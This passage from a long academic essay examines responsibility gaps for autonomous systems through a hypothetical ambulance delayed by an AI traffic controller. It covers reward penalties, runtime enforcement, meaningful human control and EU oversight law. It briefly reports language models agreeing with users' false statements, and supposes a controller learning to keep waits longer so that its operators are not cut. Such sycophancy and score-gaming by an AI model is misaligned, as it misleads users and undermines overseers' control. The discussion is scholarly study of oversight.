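Lauwaert and Oimann (2025), in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, reject the second of Himmelreich's three claims instead. They hold that a person is responsible for a harm if she helped to cause it, made her own decision, and knew or should have known what might follow, even if she could not control events once they were under way. Their example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and seriously injures a cyclist. The driver could not control the car during the seizure, but she knew that one was possible and chose to drive.

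Sparrow used the example of child soldiers to argue that a commander cannot answer for everything his troops do. Lauwaert and Oimann draw the opposite conclusion from the same example. An officer who gives a child a rifle is responsible for the civilians the child kills, because he knew this might happen and that he would be unable to prevent it. In the same way, a person who switches on a self-driving car is responsible if it hits a cyclist, because she knows that such crashes happen, even though she does not know when or where.

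Himmelreich, Porter, and Lauwaert and Oimann all argue that even if nobody could foresee the particular act, someone could foresee that kind of harm and took the risk. This answers Matthias's claim that unpredictability by itself makes blame unfair, but it doesn't show that someone is to blame. Suppose the driver with epilepsy has had no seizure for ten years, and her doctor has told her she can drive safely. She still knows there is some risk, but few people would blame her for the cyclist's injuries.

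Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke make a similar objection using the example of a careful traveller who is mugged on holiday. She knew this could happen, but it would be absurd to hold her responsible. The example is not ideal, because she put only herself at risk and the muggers are obviously to blame. Still, the objection is right that knowing about a risk is not enough to make someone responsible for the outcome. It must also be true that the person should not have taken the risk, or should have done more to reduce it.

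In the case of the delayed ambulance, this gives different results for different people:

| Actor | Harm it could foresee | Whether it took the risk carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| The manager | An ambulance stuck in traffic with nobody to clear its way | Probably. Operators were there to prevent exactly this, and he ordered no trial before he removed the last one. |
| The engineers | Signal timings that favour one road more and more | Perhaps. They could have tested a new version on a jammed avenue, but no figures suggested a problem. |
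| The app company | A crowd of drivers on one road after a closure | Perhaps. It could have spread them out, but it did not know what the signals were doing. |
| The vendor | Timings that change after the sale | Probably not, if it warned the city, since it did not know that the operators would go. |

The argument works well against the manager. To be responsible, he only needed to know that ambulances sometimes get stuck and that he was removing the only people who could free them. He did not need to understand the controller or predict that a bridge would close.

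It works less well for the first harm of its kind. As with Mary's fall from the treadmill, whether anyone could foresee such a harm depends on how one describes it, and someone who knows only that a new machine will do some harm doesn't know what to guard against. Himmelreich is right that autonomous weapons will obviously hit the wrong target sometimes, but this is obvious only because soldiers have always done so.

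Porter describes a harder case, in which a 17-year-old uses a research assistant program to write an essay on the Holocaust. The developers have taken care to keep the program away from sources of racist and sexist language. The program gives her a useful overview of the Nuremberg trials, then increasingly graphic accounts of medical experiments on children, which give her flashbacks for weeks. The developers had thought about harmful content, but not about accurate history that is too disturbing for a teenager. It is easy to say in hindsight that they should have. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may be a responsibility gap when the consequences really were unforeseeable, so they don't claim that someone is always responsible.

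Such a gap should not last long, since later developers can learn from the first case. But closed-loop systems may keep producing new gaps, because they change the conditions on which people based their expectations. The city had years of experience with ambulances in traffic, but had never dealt with a jam that its own signals had helped build over a year.

### A lack of control

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2023 that philosophers had misidentified the problem. In their later paper, they define a control gap as a difference between the causal control a machine or organisation exercises and the moral control it ought to have or at least imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A self-driving car has causal control over whether a child in the road lives or dies, but does not understand why this matters. It imitates moral control well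 enough if it reliably brakes for children anyway. Otherwise there is a control gap, even if the car has not yet hit anyone.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think people have a duty to close such gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable. They suggest four ways: making the machine a moral agent, giving people meaningful control over it, building in safety measures, and relying on social control. Someone who puts a machine to use without doing enough of this violates the duty and can be to blame for that. If people have done enough and the machine still hurts someone, the harm is an accident and no blame is missing.

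This account fits the ambulance case better than Himmelreich's because it explains the operators' role. The controller influenced who reached the hospital in time but could not recognise an ambulance. The operators supplied the moral control it lacked. When the last of them left, a control gap opened, and the manager who approved the staffing cut had a duty to close it.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object to treating the remaining harms as accidents. They point out that an employee who makes far fewer mistakes than her colleagues is still responsible if she does something wrong, and that her good record doesn't turn the wrong into an accident. But the comparison assumes that somebody has done wrong, which Hindriks and Veluwenkamp deny in the remaining cases. The objection does succeed against a company that cites its car's low accident rate to excuse a crash it could easily have prevented.

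A more serious difficulty is that several people may share the duty without any of them recognising it as theirs. The controller and the navigation app might each have been acceptably safe alone. Nobody decided to use them together, so it was nobody's job to check whether the combination was safe. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci would call this a gap in active responsibility, and it could leave the city with nobody to blame for the part of the jam that the combination caused.

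Veluwenkamp has since moved further from the original concept, arguing in *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) that it is defective and should be split into "epistemic responsibility gaps", which concern knowledge, and "control misalignments". The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Lauwaert and Oimann describe a man who steps in chewing gum. Somebody dropped it and is to blame, but he will never find out who. A better record of events can help with this kind of ignorance, but it could not have got the ambulance to the hospital.

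### Several ways to be responsible

Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that no gap exists because responsibility takes many forms. People may judge what an act reveals about someone's character, ask for her reasons, or blame and punish her. If one of these responses is inappropriate, another may be suitable. For example, a hospital might not blame a surgeon for a robot's error but could reasonably ask why she used the robot on that patient. Oimann and Tollon place Tigard among philosophers who think people's practices of holding one another responsible determine who is responsible. On this view, new machines may change those practices without leaving a gap in them.

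According to Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, Tigard would extend some of these practices to machines. He thinks machines should suffer the consequences of harmful behaviour in a way that makes them improve. Engineers already correct systems by reinforcement learning, but Sparrow would call this repair rather than punishment.

A whole society can be wrong about who is responsible, which is a problem for views that start from practice. Oimann and Tollon ask what would follow if most people began to hold young children morally responsible. It would be absurd to conclude that the children were responsible. Philosophers who start from practice usually answer that a response must also be fitting. But then they have to explain what makes blame fitting, which is hard to do without mentioning what the person knew and could control. Tigard may be right that some response is always fitting, but it does not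 follow that blame always is.

### Too many people to ask

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further than Tigard and argues that AI creates too many responsible people. He means responsible in the sense of answerability, which is close to accountability, rather than blame. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type. He calls this answerability "strict" because it does not require fault.

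Kiener models his view on the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. If the driver told the parents that the death was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, he would insult them. He owes it to them to acknowledge his part in the death, even if all he can say beyond that is that he did his best. Kiener draws on the legal philosopher John Gardner, who argued that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to do what it requires. For example, parents who have a reason to take their children to the beach today, and don't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver had a reason to avoid hitting anyone, and once he has hit a child, answering to the parents is part of the next best way to act on that reason.

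Some people deny that the driver is responsible in any sense. The philosopher David Shoemaker holds that people are answerable only for what reflects their judgement, and the driver's judgement was sound. Kiener admits that he has no decisive argument against this, and offers his view as the best explanation of what the driver seems to owe.

With an autonomous vehicle, far more people are in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software that speeds up a car when the road seems clear, but it sometimes treats a brief gap in fog as a clear road. Dan, the owner, fits tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The car skids and crashes, and neither weakness alone would have caused the crash. Kiener considers both people answerable for the whole crash. He agrees with the philosopher Michael Zimmerman that one person's responsibility does not shrink just because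 more people are involved. A smaller contribution may weaken someone's obligation to answer, but does not remove it. Testers, regulators, interface designers and executives also have obligations to guard against crashes, so many of them will usually be answerable too.

In the ambulance case, several hundred drivers followed the app onto the avenue that evening. Each of them slightly lengthened the queue, and drivers generally have an obligation not to obstruct ambulances. If that is enough to meet Kiener's two conditions, every one of them is answerable for the patient's death. Her family would learn much more from the manager than from the drivers, nearly all of whom could say only that they were on the way home.

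Kiener presents the practical problem as a dilemma. Nobody can hold all these people answerable, but picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He weakens the second half of the dilemma by allowing that it may be appropriate to approach those with more responsibility first. Questioning the manager before the drivers would not be arbitrary, since the manager could have kept an operator and none of the drivers could have prevented the jam.

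He also suggests that someone in a suitable position, such as the mayor, could volunteer to take responsibility for the death publicly. Critics have objected that nobody can create responsibility just by announcing it. Kiener can reply that such a person was already answerable, and that by stepping forward she permits others to single her out.

Even so, people could be answerable for a harm without anyone being culpable for it, which is the gap that worried Matthias and Sparrow. Kiener replies that a society with a fair and workable practice of answering for harms has no clear need for blame as well, except where the answers reveal a fault. That depends on whether victims would be satisfied with answers alone, and Danaher's argument about retribution suggests that many would not. Kiener also does not require a good explanation, so people could answer for a harm in his sense and still leave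 what Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call a moral accountability gap.

### Whether a gap would matter

Peter Königs asked in 2022 what would be so bad about a responsibility gap. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke summarise his argument as saying that it is unclear when, if ever, gaps occur and why they would matter morally. Lauwaert and Oimann consider two reasons gaps might matter. One is that people hold each other responsible to prevent further harm. But if a hiring program ignores all applications from women, a programmer may be able to repair it without anyone being punished. The other is that punishing an offender affirms the victim's worth. They point out that a funeral does this too, even when nobody is to blame for the death.

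The point about prevention has a weakness, because a repair comes after the first victims, while the prospect of blame can make people careful before there are any. If the manager had expected to be held personally responsible for a late ambulance, he might have kept an operator. If someone did do wrong, a funeral is also a poor substitute for blame, because it honours the dead person without acknowledging the wrong. Lauwaert and Oimann's argument is more convincing when everyone took proper care, because there is then no wrong to acknowledge, and a society can still compensate the family and repair the system.

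### Blame for the risk and blame for the death

A defender of responsibility gaps can accept most of these arguments and reply that blame for taking a risk is not blame for the death. Himmelreich concedes this when he drops the claim that the commander is responsible for the particular bombing. In the city, the manager cut a post without a trial because the figures looked good. If the bridge had stayed open, he might have received a mild reprimand. The patient's family have lost her, and the only person they can blame is a man who skipped a trial. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks mention that a responsibility gap can also be a matter of degree, existing whenever the available blame falls short of the severity of the event. By that definition, gaps may be common.

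But this mismatch also occurs without machines. Suppose two drivers speed through a village equally fast, and one of them hits and kills a child who runs into the road. Both drivers took the same risk, but under English law the maximum sentence for dangerous driving is two years in prison, or life if it kills someone. Philosophers call this moral luck and disagree about whether it is fair.

Either answer is a problem for the gap theorist. If luck can add to what a person deserves, the manager can be to blame for the death itself, and Matthias was wrong to hold that people are responsible only for outcomes they controlled. If luck cannot add anything, both drivers deserve the same blame, for speeding through a village. The manager's blame for taking the risk is then all the blame anyone could deserve, so no blame is missing.

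This reply assumes that somebody took a risk carelessly. If everyone took reasonable care, Köhler and Hindriks and Veluwenkamp would call the harm an accident. Sparrow would not say this of the aircraft in his example, because it killed the surrendering soldiers on purpose. Himmelreich's definition of a gap requires that a human who did the same thing would have been responsible.

A person in the traffic controller's place, who set the signals from queue counts alone and could not tell an ambulance from a van, would not have been to blame for the patient's death. The controller's part in the death therefore leaves no responsibility gap by Himmelreich's definition. An operator who failed to clear the route would have been to blame, but the manager had removed the last operator.

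## Whether optimising an objective can protect responsibility

The city judged its traffic controller only by the average wait at junctions, which kept falling while the city lost the people who could clear a route. Basir sees this as a general fault of objective-based design, in which engineers build a system to maximise a score and then judge it by that score. A defender of this approach could answer that the city simply chose a poor score.

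### What a score leaves out

Engineers usually score one decision or one version of a system at a time. If each monthly retraining lengthens the avenue's green phase by 3%, no single version looks drastic, but after a year the phase is 43% longer. Fairness tests can fail in the same way. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) mentions research on how fairness rules change a population over time. For example, a bank that lends more to a disadvantaged group may pass a fairness test this year, yet leave many of the new borrowers with worse credit records if they default.

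A score may also omit what matters. The average wait doesn't depend on how many operators are on duty, so it was as good with none as with three. The fatal delay barely changes it either, since if 50,000 vehicles cross the city's junctions that evening, nine extra minutes for one of them add about a hundredth of a second to the average. In Basir's risk-scoring agency, neither the accuracy of the scores nor the gap in error rates between groups measures whether a claimant can still get a decision changed.

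A city could fix both problems fairly easily by comparing each version with last year's and reporting the number of operators alongside the average wait. A score is harder to fix when the system's own actions have shaped the data it is based on.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of a navigation app that sends drivers leaving a concert down a side road because it is the fastest route, until so many take it that it is no longer the fastest. Sometimes the effect is intended, as when a school district predicts which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that it can help them. If the help works, the predictions turn out wrong.

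Let $\theta$ stand for a model's settings and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that appear once people use the model. $\text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta'))$ is then the average error of model $\theta$ on the data that model $\theta'$ brings about. Two kinds of model could count as a solution, one stable and one optimal:

$$\theta_{\text{stable}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{stable}})) \qquad \theta_{\text{optimal}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\, \text{Risk}(\theta, \mathcal{D}(\theta))$$

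A stable model is the best one for the data it produces, so retraining leaves it unchanged. An optimal model does at least as well on the data it produces as any other model would do on its own data.

These can be different models. Suppose another city can give its main road short or long green phases, and long ones attract more cars.

| Setting | Average wait in the traffic that short greens attract | Average wait in the traffic that long greens attract |
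|---|---|---|
| Short greens | 40 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Long greens | 38 seconds | 50 seconds |

The city starts with short greens. Its engineers test both settings on current traffic, find that long greens would save two seconds, and switch. More cars arrive, and the average wait rises to 50 seconds. The engineers test again and find that returning to short greens would raise it to 60, so they keep the long ones. Both tests were accurate, but the city has moved from the optimal setting to one that is merely stable, and its drivers wait ten seconds longer than before.

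Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining settles on a stable model that is close to optimal. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that a much wider class of methods reaches stability, however people react to the model. This class includes any method that updates as data arrive and whose long-run average error is no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight. But engineers can learn little from stability about whether a system is good. They can confirm that a model is stable by examining only the data it produces, but to confirm that it is optimal, they have to know what every alternative would have produced.

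The standard theory also assumes that people react to each model as if it were the first. In the ambulance case, the manager cut the operators because of a year of good results, so the same controller would have had a different effect in its first month. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe an extension in which people's reactions depend on the past, which is closer to what happens in a city.

### Patrols that find the crime they look for

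*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) works out how far such feedback can go. In its simplest model, a police force has one officer for two neighbourhoods. An urn holds red balls for one neighbourhood and black balls for the other, and the mix represents the force's belief about where crime happens. Each day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of that colour goes into the urn.

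If both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the urn never reliably shows this. The long-run mix depends on chance and on how many balls of each colour were there at the start. If the rates are 10% in A and 11% in B, a fair division would send the officer to B 52% of the time. But whenever a new ball goes in, the probability that it is one of B's is

$$\frac{0.11\,n_B}{0.10\,n_A + 0.11\,n_B}$$

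where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the current numbers of balls. With 100 of each, this is 52%. Every ball added for B raises it, and in the long run B receives all the patrols.

Ensign and colleagues also ran the model with figures for drug crime in Oakland, California. The busier of two districts should have received 56.7% of patrols, in proportion to estimated drug use, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there. When the model also included crimes reported by residents, the distortion shrank but did not disappear.

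They propose a simple repair. If the police go to a neighbourhood 90% of the time, the force should discard 90% of the crimes that patrols discover there before updating its model. With this change, the urn settled on the correct proportions. In simulations of PredPol, a program that police forces were using at the time, the predictions also moved close to the correct proportions, though they remained noisy. The repair assumes that a patrol discovers crime at the true rate wherever it goes, so it may not work if officers search more aggressively in one district.

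This kind of feedback therefore does little to excuse the people who run a system. A police force knows where it sent its patrols, so it can correct its records. The city's engineers could have partly corrected their traffic counts if they had asked the app company for its rerouting data.

### Trading a later harm for a gain now

Even a score that includes the harm may allow the system to buy it. Learning systems commonly use a discount factor, a number below 1 that reduces the weight of a reward or penalty for each step of delay. At a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 10,000 due in 50 steps has a present weight of

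$$10{,}000 \times 0.9^{50} \approx 52$$

A system that can gain 100 immediately by incurring this penalty will do so. If the penalty is 20,000, its present weight is about 103, which exceeds the gain, so the system does not incur it. If each step is a week, 50 steps is roughly the time between the controller's first changes and the patient's death.

The size of the penalty needed to outweigh an immediate gain of 100 depends heavily on the delay and the discount factor:

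| Steps until the harm | Penalty needed at 0.9 | Penalty needed at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 287 | 111 |
| 50 | 19,403 | 165 |
| 100 | About 3.8 million | 273 |

Designers can therefore easily set the penalty for a slow harm too low. A designer who finds that a penalty of 300 prevents collisions ten steps ahead may use the same penalty for erosion that takes 100 steps, where it has almost no effect. They can avoid this mistake by calculating the penalty's effect in advance, if they know roughly how long the harm takes to occur.

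### Whether a reachable harm must happen

Basir argues in his Theorem 2 that if a system can reach an unacceptable state, no objective, whatever its penalties, can guarantee that the system will avoid that state indefinitely. He says the same of any oversight that reacts only after a violation. In his proof sketch, he reasons that an objective changes how likely a system is to take each path but not which paths exist. Because the system explores, he argues, every path keeps some probability above zero, so over unlimited time the system will take one that leads to the unacceptable state.

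The arithmetic behind this is sound if the probability stays constant. A system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster each day has about a two in three chance of at least one disaster in 30 years. But the probability can shrink while staying above zero. If the risk is 1% in the first year and halves every year after that, the total risk never exceeds 2%, however long the system runs. Engineers can also stop a system from exploring after training it. The theorem therefore depends on the system continuing to try every path, which not all optimisers do.

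A system may never do something it is physically able to do. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner can drive off the top stair of a flat. But if it has an accurate map, its score includes a large enough penalty for falling, and it always takes the action with the highest total score, it will clean the flat without ever falling.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this for systems whose actions have fixed results. They consider the set of states from which a system can still avoid failure forever. From any state outside this set, the system will eventually fail whatever it does. If there is an upper limit on how long that failure can take, any large enough finite penalty makes every optimal controller stay inside the set.

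*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) reaches the same result by comparing a safe action with an unsafe one. Suppose each step brings a reward between $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$, the discount factor is $\gamma$, and an unsafe action leads to failure within $H$ steps, after which the system pays a cost $C$ at every step forever. The unsafe action is then worth at most

$$\frac{r_{\max}(1-\gamma^H) - C\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}$$

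The safe action is worth at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, because the system can continue safely forever. The safe action is therefore always better if

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^H} - r_{\max}$$

Theorem 2 is false as stated, because a finite, fully known system can have a reachable bad state and an objective that keeps the system away from it. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and failure within 50 steps, any penalty above about 193 per step is enough to keep it away.

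### When penalties fail

Few real systems are fully known, and chance affects nearly all of them. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) studies systems whose actions have uncertain results. It defines a safe system as one that makes the probability of harm as low as possible, which may still be well above zero. In one test world, a program has to reach a goal without touching lava, but a quarter of the time a random move replaces the one it chose.

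In their formula, the necessary penalty grows with the longest time a task may be expected to take and shrinks as the program gains control over the outcome, which they measure from 0 to 1. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1 and a task takes at most ten steps on average, the penalty must be slightly more than 10 with full control and slightly more than 100 at a control level of 0.1. It rises without limit as control approaches 0. With no control, no penalty can help, just as no signal change could help the ambulance once it was in the queue. The control condition for human responsibility has a similar basis, since blame cannot make people avoid what they had no power to avoid.

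The right penalty is also hard to find. Massiani and colleagues say that it is often impossible to compute the smallest one that works. An enormous penalty is safe in theory, but Nangue Tasse and colleagues found that large penalties slowed learning. Their own method lets the program estimate the penalty as it runs, and in an uncertain world the estimate rises each time the program enters an unsafe state. This is acceptable when the unsafe state is lava in a simulation, but a city could not let its controller learn the penalty for a death through repeated deaths.

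A more surprising failure occurs when the designer wants to allow a little risk. Massiani and colleagues describe a system that chooses between a safe action and a rewarding but unsafe one, with a risk limit that permits the unsafe action 10% of the time. If the penalty is below a certain level, it is optimal to take the unsafe action every time, and if the penalty is above that level, it is optimal never to take it. Exactly at that level, the two actions are worth the same, so taking the unsafe action 10% of the time is optimal, but so is taking it every time. A penalty can therefore rule out an avoidable harm, but it cannot reliably keep a risk at a chosen level. Most public services must accept some risk, so this limitation matters more to a city than Theorem 2 does.

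### Adding the missing quantities

Basir's second argument against reward-based models is that they leave out history. In the usual model, a Markov decision process, what may happen next depends only on the present state and the chosen action. He thinks this conceals how reliance builds up and oversight declines. He concedes that engineers can add memory to the state, for instance by including the number of operators and the time since one of them last cleared a route, but he still objects that the result is hard to read and audit.

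That is a reasonable preference, but Petri nets are memoryless too. In the worked net for the ambulance, the current tokens alone determine which events can happen next. From a marking with two operators and no reliance, the same events can follow whether the city reached it in a month or in ten years. History matters only because the modeller chose to count operators and reliance, and a modeller can count the same things in a Markov decision process.

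Petri nets have the advantage that they can include events nobody controls through the score. The controller does not decide how many operators the city employs, so a penalty for having none gives it no direct way to prevent the last operator from being dismissed. If managers cut staff whenever waits are short, the controller might learn to keep waits slightly longer so that the operators stay. No city would want to protect its ambulances by lengthening waits. The manager made the decision to dismiss the last operator, so the limit on that decision has to apply to him.

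### Checking a hard limit

A hard constraint forbids a state or an action, whatever the system could gain from it. Engineers can trust the constraint only if they can check that it covers every route to the harm, and for systems modelled as Petri nets this may be extremely difficult. *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Elementary* (2018) disproved a conjecture that the problem could be solved with at most exponential memory. Leroux's *The Reachability Problem for Petri Nets is Not Primitive Recursive* (2021) and Czerwiński and Orlikowski's *Reachability in Vector Addition Systems is Ackermann-complete* (2021) then established its exact difficulty. In the worst case, the work grows like the Ackermann function, whose value for the inputs 4 and 2 has 19,729 digits.

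No method can determine what every net with inhibitor arcs can reach, because these arcs let a net test whether a count is zero. Marvin Minsky showed in the 1960s that a machine with two counters and this test can carry out any computation. A method that worked for every such net would therefore also determine whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. So Basir can guarantee less about these nets, his most flexible, than about the others.

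In practice, an engineer rarely has to solve the problem in this form. Many safety questions are only about whether a net can reach a marking with at least a certain number of tokens in some places, for instance at least 40 cars in a queue. According to *Compiling Petri Net Mutual Reachability in Presburger* (2022), this easier problem, called coverability, still needs exponential memory in the worst case, but efficient tools exist for it. The engineer can also use coverability to check for "no operators" by adding a place that counts vacancies. This turns a condition on having few tokens into one on having many. If the city has three posts, having no operators is the same as having three vacancies.

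A net is "bounded" if the number of tokens in each place is capped. This removes the unsolvable cases because the number of markings is then finite. With $n$ places and at most $k$ tokens in each, there are at most $(k+1)^n$ markings, so a computer can in principle list them all, with or without inhibitor arcs. The worked net for the ambulance has only 12 possible markings if it allows at most two reliance tokens. Six places with up to ten tokens each give about 1.8 million markings, which is easy for a computer, but twenty such places give more than 600 billion billion. Tools can often, but not always, avoid listing every marking.

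A city could therefore check a small, bounded model of its staffing rules and get a definite answer. The answer would apply only to the model, so someone would still have to make sure the city followed those rules.

### Enforcing rules while the system runs

Engineers can also watch a system in operation and block or change its actions. In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) do this for a robot that helps diabetes patients with exercise and meals in a rehabilitation centre. They wrote nine rules for the robot with help from outside experts. Each rule has a default response and may have exceptions that begin with "unless".

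One rule covers a patient who is not exercising:

- By default, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise.
- If the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, it encourages them.
- If it has already encouraged them, it asks on its screen how they are and what they would like to do.
- If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends the session and alerts a nurse.

When several exceptions apply, the last one listed takes priority, so the patient's health comes before the exercise target. A separate program, the enforcer, monitors the robot and its surroundings, determines which rule applies and changes the robot's behaviour if necessary. Staff can add or remove rules without rebuilding the robot. De Sanctis and colleagues tested the enforcer in simulation and on a real robot, and report that it followed the rules with negligible delay.

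An enforcer does not need to predict everything a system could do, so it is practical where a full reachability check is not. However, it may act too late. Massiani and colleagues point out that forbidding each step that leads directly to failure isn't enough, because the system may already have passed the point from which it can avoid failing. A good rule has to apply before that point, and finding the point may require the kind of analysis that the enforcer was supposed to make unnecessary.

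An enforcer in the delayed ambulance case could have cleared the avenue whenever an ambulance approached, but only if the city had given it a way to detect ambulances. It could also have stopped the controller from sending more cars into a full road. The staffing cuts would still have needed a separate rule for managers. Whoever approved a target without either safeguard may be to blame.

### Whether an optimiser can treat a limit as binding

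In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) raises the deeper objection that a system which only maximises a score cannot be governed by norms. To be governed by a norm, a system must be able to treat some limits as impossible to trade away and to stop when one of them is under threat. Sarma argues that an optimiser can do neither, because its designers have converted every value into points on one scale and it always chooses the option with the most points. If accuracy is worth 100 points, the system will give it up for 101 points of user satisfaction.

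The argument mainly concerns language models trained on human ratings. Sarma cites these models' tendency to agree with a user's false statements as evidence that they trade accuracy for approval. The tendency is real, but it could also come from ratings that reward agreement too highly, so it does not rule out that other ratings could prevent the trade.

Sarma rejects several possible solutions. An infinite penalty is mathematically unstable and still part of a calculation. An outside filter manages the system without giving it any norms of its own. A strict ranking, in which the system considers satisfaction only after securing accuracy, supposedly contains a hidden exchange rate, because the designer has to decide how much accuracy is enough.

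The reply about penalties leaves out cases where a finite penalty is enough. If user satisfaction can never be worth more than 10 points, the system can never gain the 101 points that would outweigh the penalty, so it always chooses accuracy. Massiani and colleagues prove that a finite penalty is also enough for a wide range of other systems with limited rewards. The reply about rankings is stronger, since accuracy comes in degrees and a designer has to set a threshold. But some limits are either met or not, such as having at least one operator on duty, so the system has no degrees to trade away.

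Sarma could accept all this and still say that such a system only behaves as if the limit were binding. That distinction matters for whether the system is an agent, but much less to a patient in an ambulance, who just needs the route to be clear. Sarma would call De Sanctis and colleagues' enforcer outside management, but that may be all that safety requires.

Sarma also calls the responsibility gap a "mirage", arguing that an optimiser cannot be responsible for anything, so responsibility stays with its designers, the organisations that use it and its operators. But Matthias's worry was that the people around the machine may lack control and knowledge, which could be true even if the machine is not an agent. Sarma's conclusion is more convincing for the decisions people make before a system runs, such as which harms to include in the score, how heavily to penalise them and which limits to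 make absolute. Someone makes those decisions while the system is still under human control, and can be asked to justify them.

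## Whether human oversight and records can keep someone responsible

Decisions that people make before a system runs can cover only what they foresaw. Legislators and engineers therefore often want someone to watch the system while it runs, or at least a record that shows afterwards who did what. The person watching can be culpable for what the system does only if they understand it and can still change it. A record may help to find someone who is culpable.

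### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons. The campaign group Article 36 demanded that people, not computers, stay in control of decisions to use lethal force and so remain morally responsible for them. Many governments and scholars agreed, but engineers had no detailed account of what such control required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*.

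A person can be "in the loop" without controlling anything important. Someone whose job is to press a button whenever a light comes on, for example, has too little information and too few options. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* adds that operators often have little time to decide, and that the way a system presents information can bias them. According to *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, involving a person guarantees nothing if the system works at a pace and scale far beyond human ability.

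Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which people control an action if the process that leads to it is their own and responds to reasons. Suppose a man with severe agoraphobia sees someone in the street who needs help, but cannot make himself go outside. He lacks control because he recognises a strong reason to help but cannot act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine and the people around it as a single process of this kind, which has to meet two conditions.

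Their "tracking" condition requires the process to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation, so that it would behave differently if those reasons were different. A program can give the right answers and still fail this test. In one of their examples, a program learns to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow, which appears in most of the wolf pictures, so it would mistake a husky in the snow for a wolf.

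The other condition, "tracing", requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of it. *Meaningful human control* (2021) specifies that this includes understanding the system's possible effects on the world. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. In an emergency, he may have no time to do anything but rely on it. If he failed to check beforehand that the system would let him do what he ought to do, he may be responsible for a collision he could no longer prevent. If he did check, the designers or inspectors he had to rely on may be responsible instead.

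In the ambulance case, the city met the tracking condition while it had operators, because an operator would turn the signals green to let an ambulance through. The controller alone would have set the same timings whether the vehicle in the queue was an ambulance or a van. The city probably failed the tracing condition too, because the engineers understood the timings and the manager understood the operators' job, but nobody understood how changes to both would affect ambulances.

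The manager may still be responsible for removing the operators without finding out what would happen, just as a pilot is responsible for skipping his checks. A system can therefore fail the tracing condition because no one understands it, even though someone is to blame for that lack of understanding.

Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee a good result either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons a system should track. They accept that a system could be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals.

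### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act turns human oversight into a legal duty for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 14*. The people in charge of oversight must be able to understand and monitor the system. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the rest of the list, which says that they must also be able to:

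- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces;
- interpret the system's output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar.

No company has to comply with Article 14 yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force in July postponed them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as choosing among job applicants. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

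Article 14 of the AI Act mainly requires a system's maker to make oversight possible. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises this focus on the maker because it does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. It also points out that a duty to make people aware of the bias is hard to enforce. A maker can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many cases each employee handles in an hour.

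Annex III includes safety components used to manage road traffic. The city's controller might not count as one, since its only target was shorter waits. If it did, the vendor would have had to provide a way to override it. The controller already had an override, but the city had nobody left to use it. Article 26 of the Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The last staffing cut would probably have broken that rule.

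### When approvals outnumber checks

A city can have many operators and still lack oversight. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how this happens in software companies where AI agents change code. Automated checks test each change, and a human reviewer then approves it. The reviewer reads and understands the code when there are few changes, but when there are a great many, she still has to approve each one without having time to understand it.

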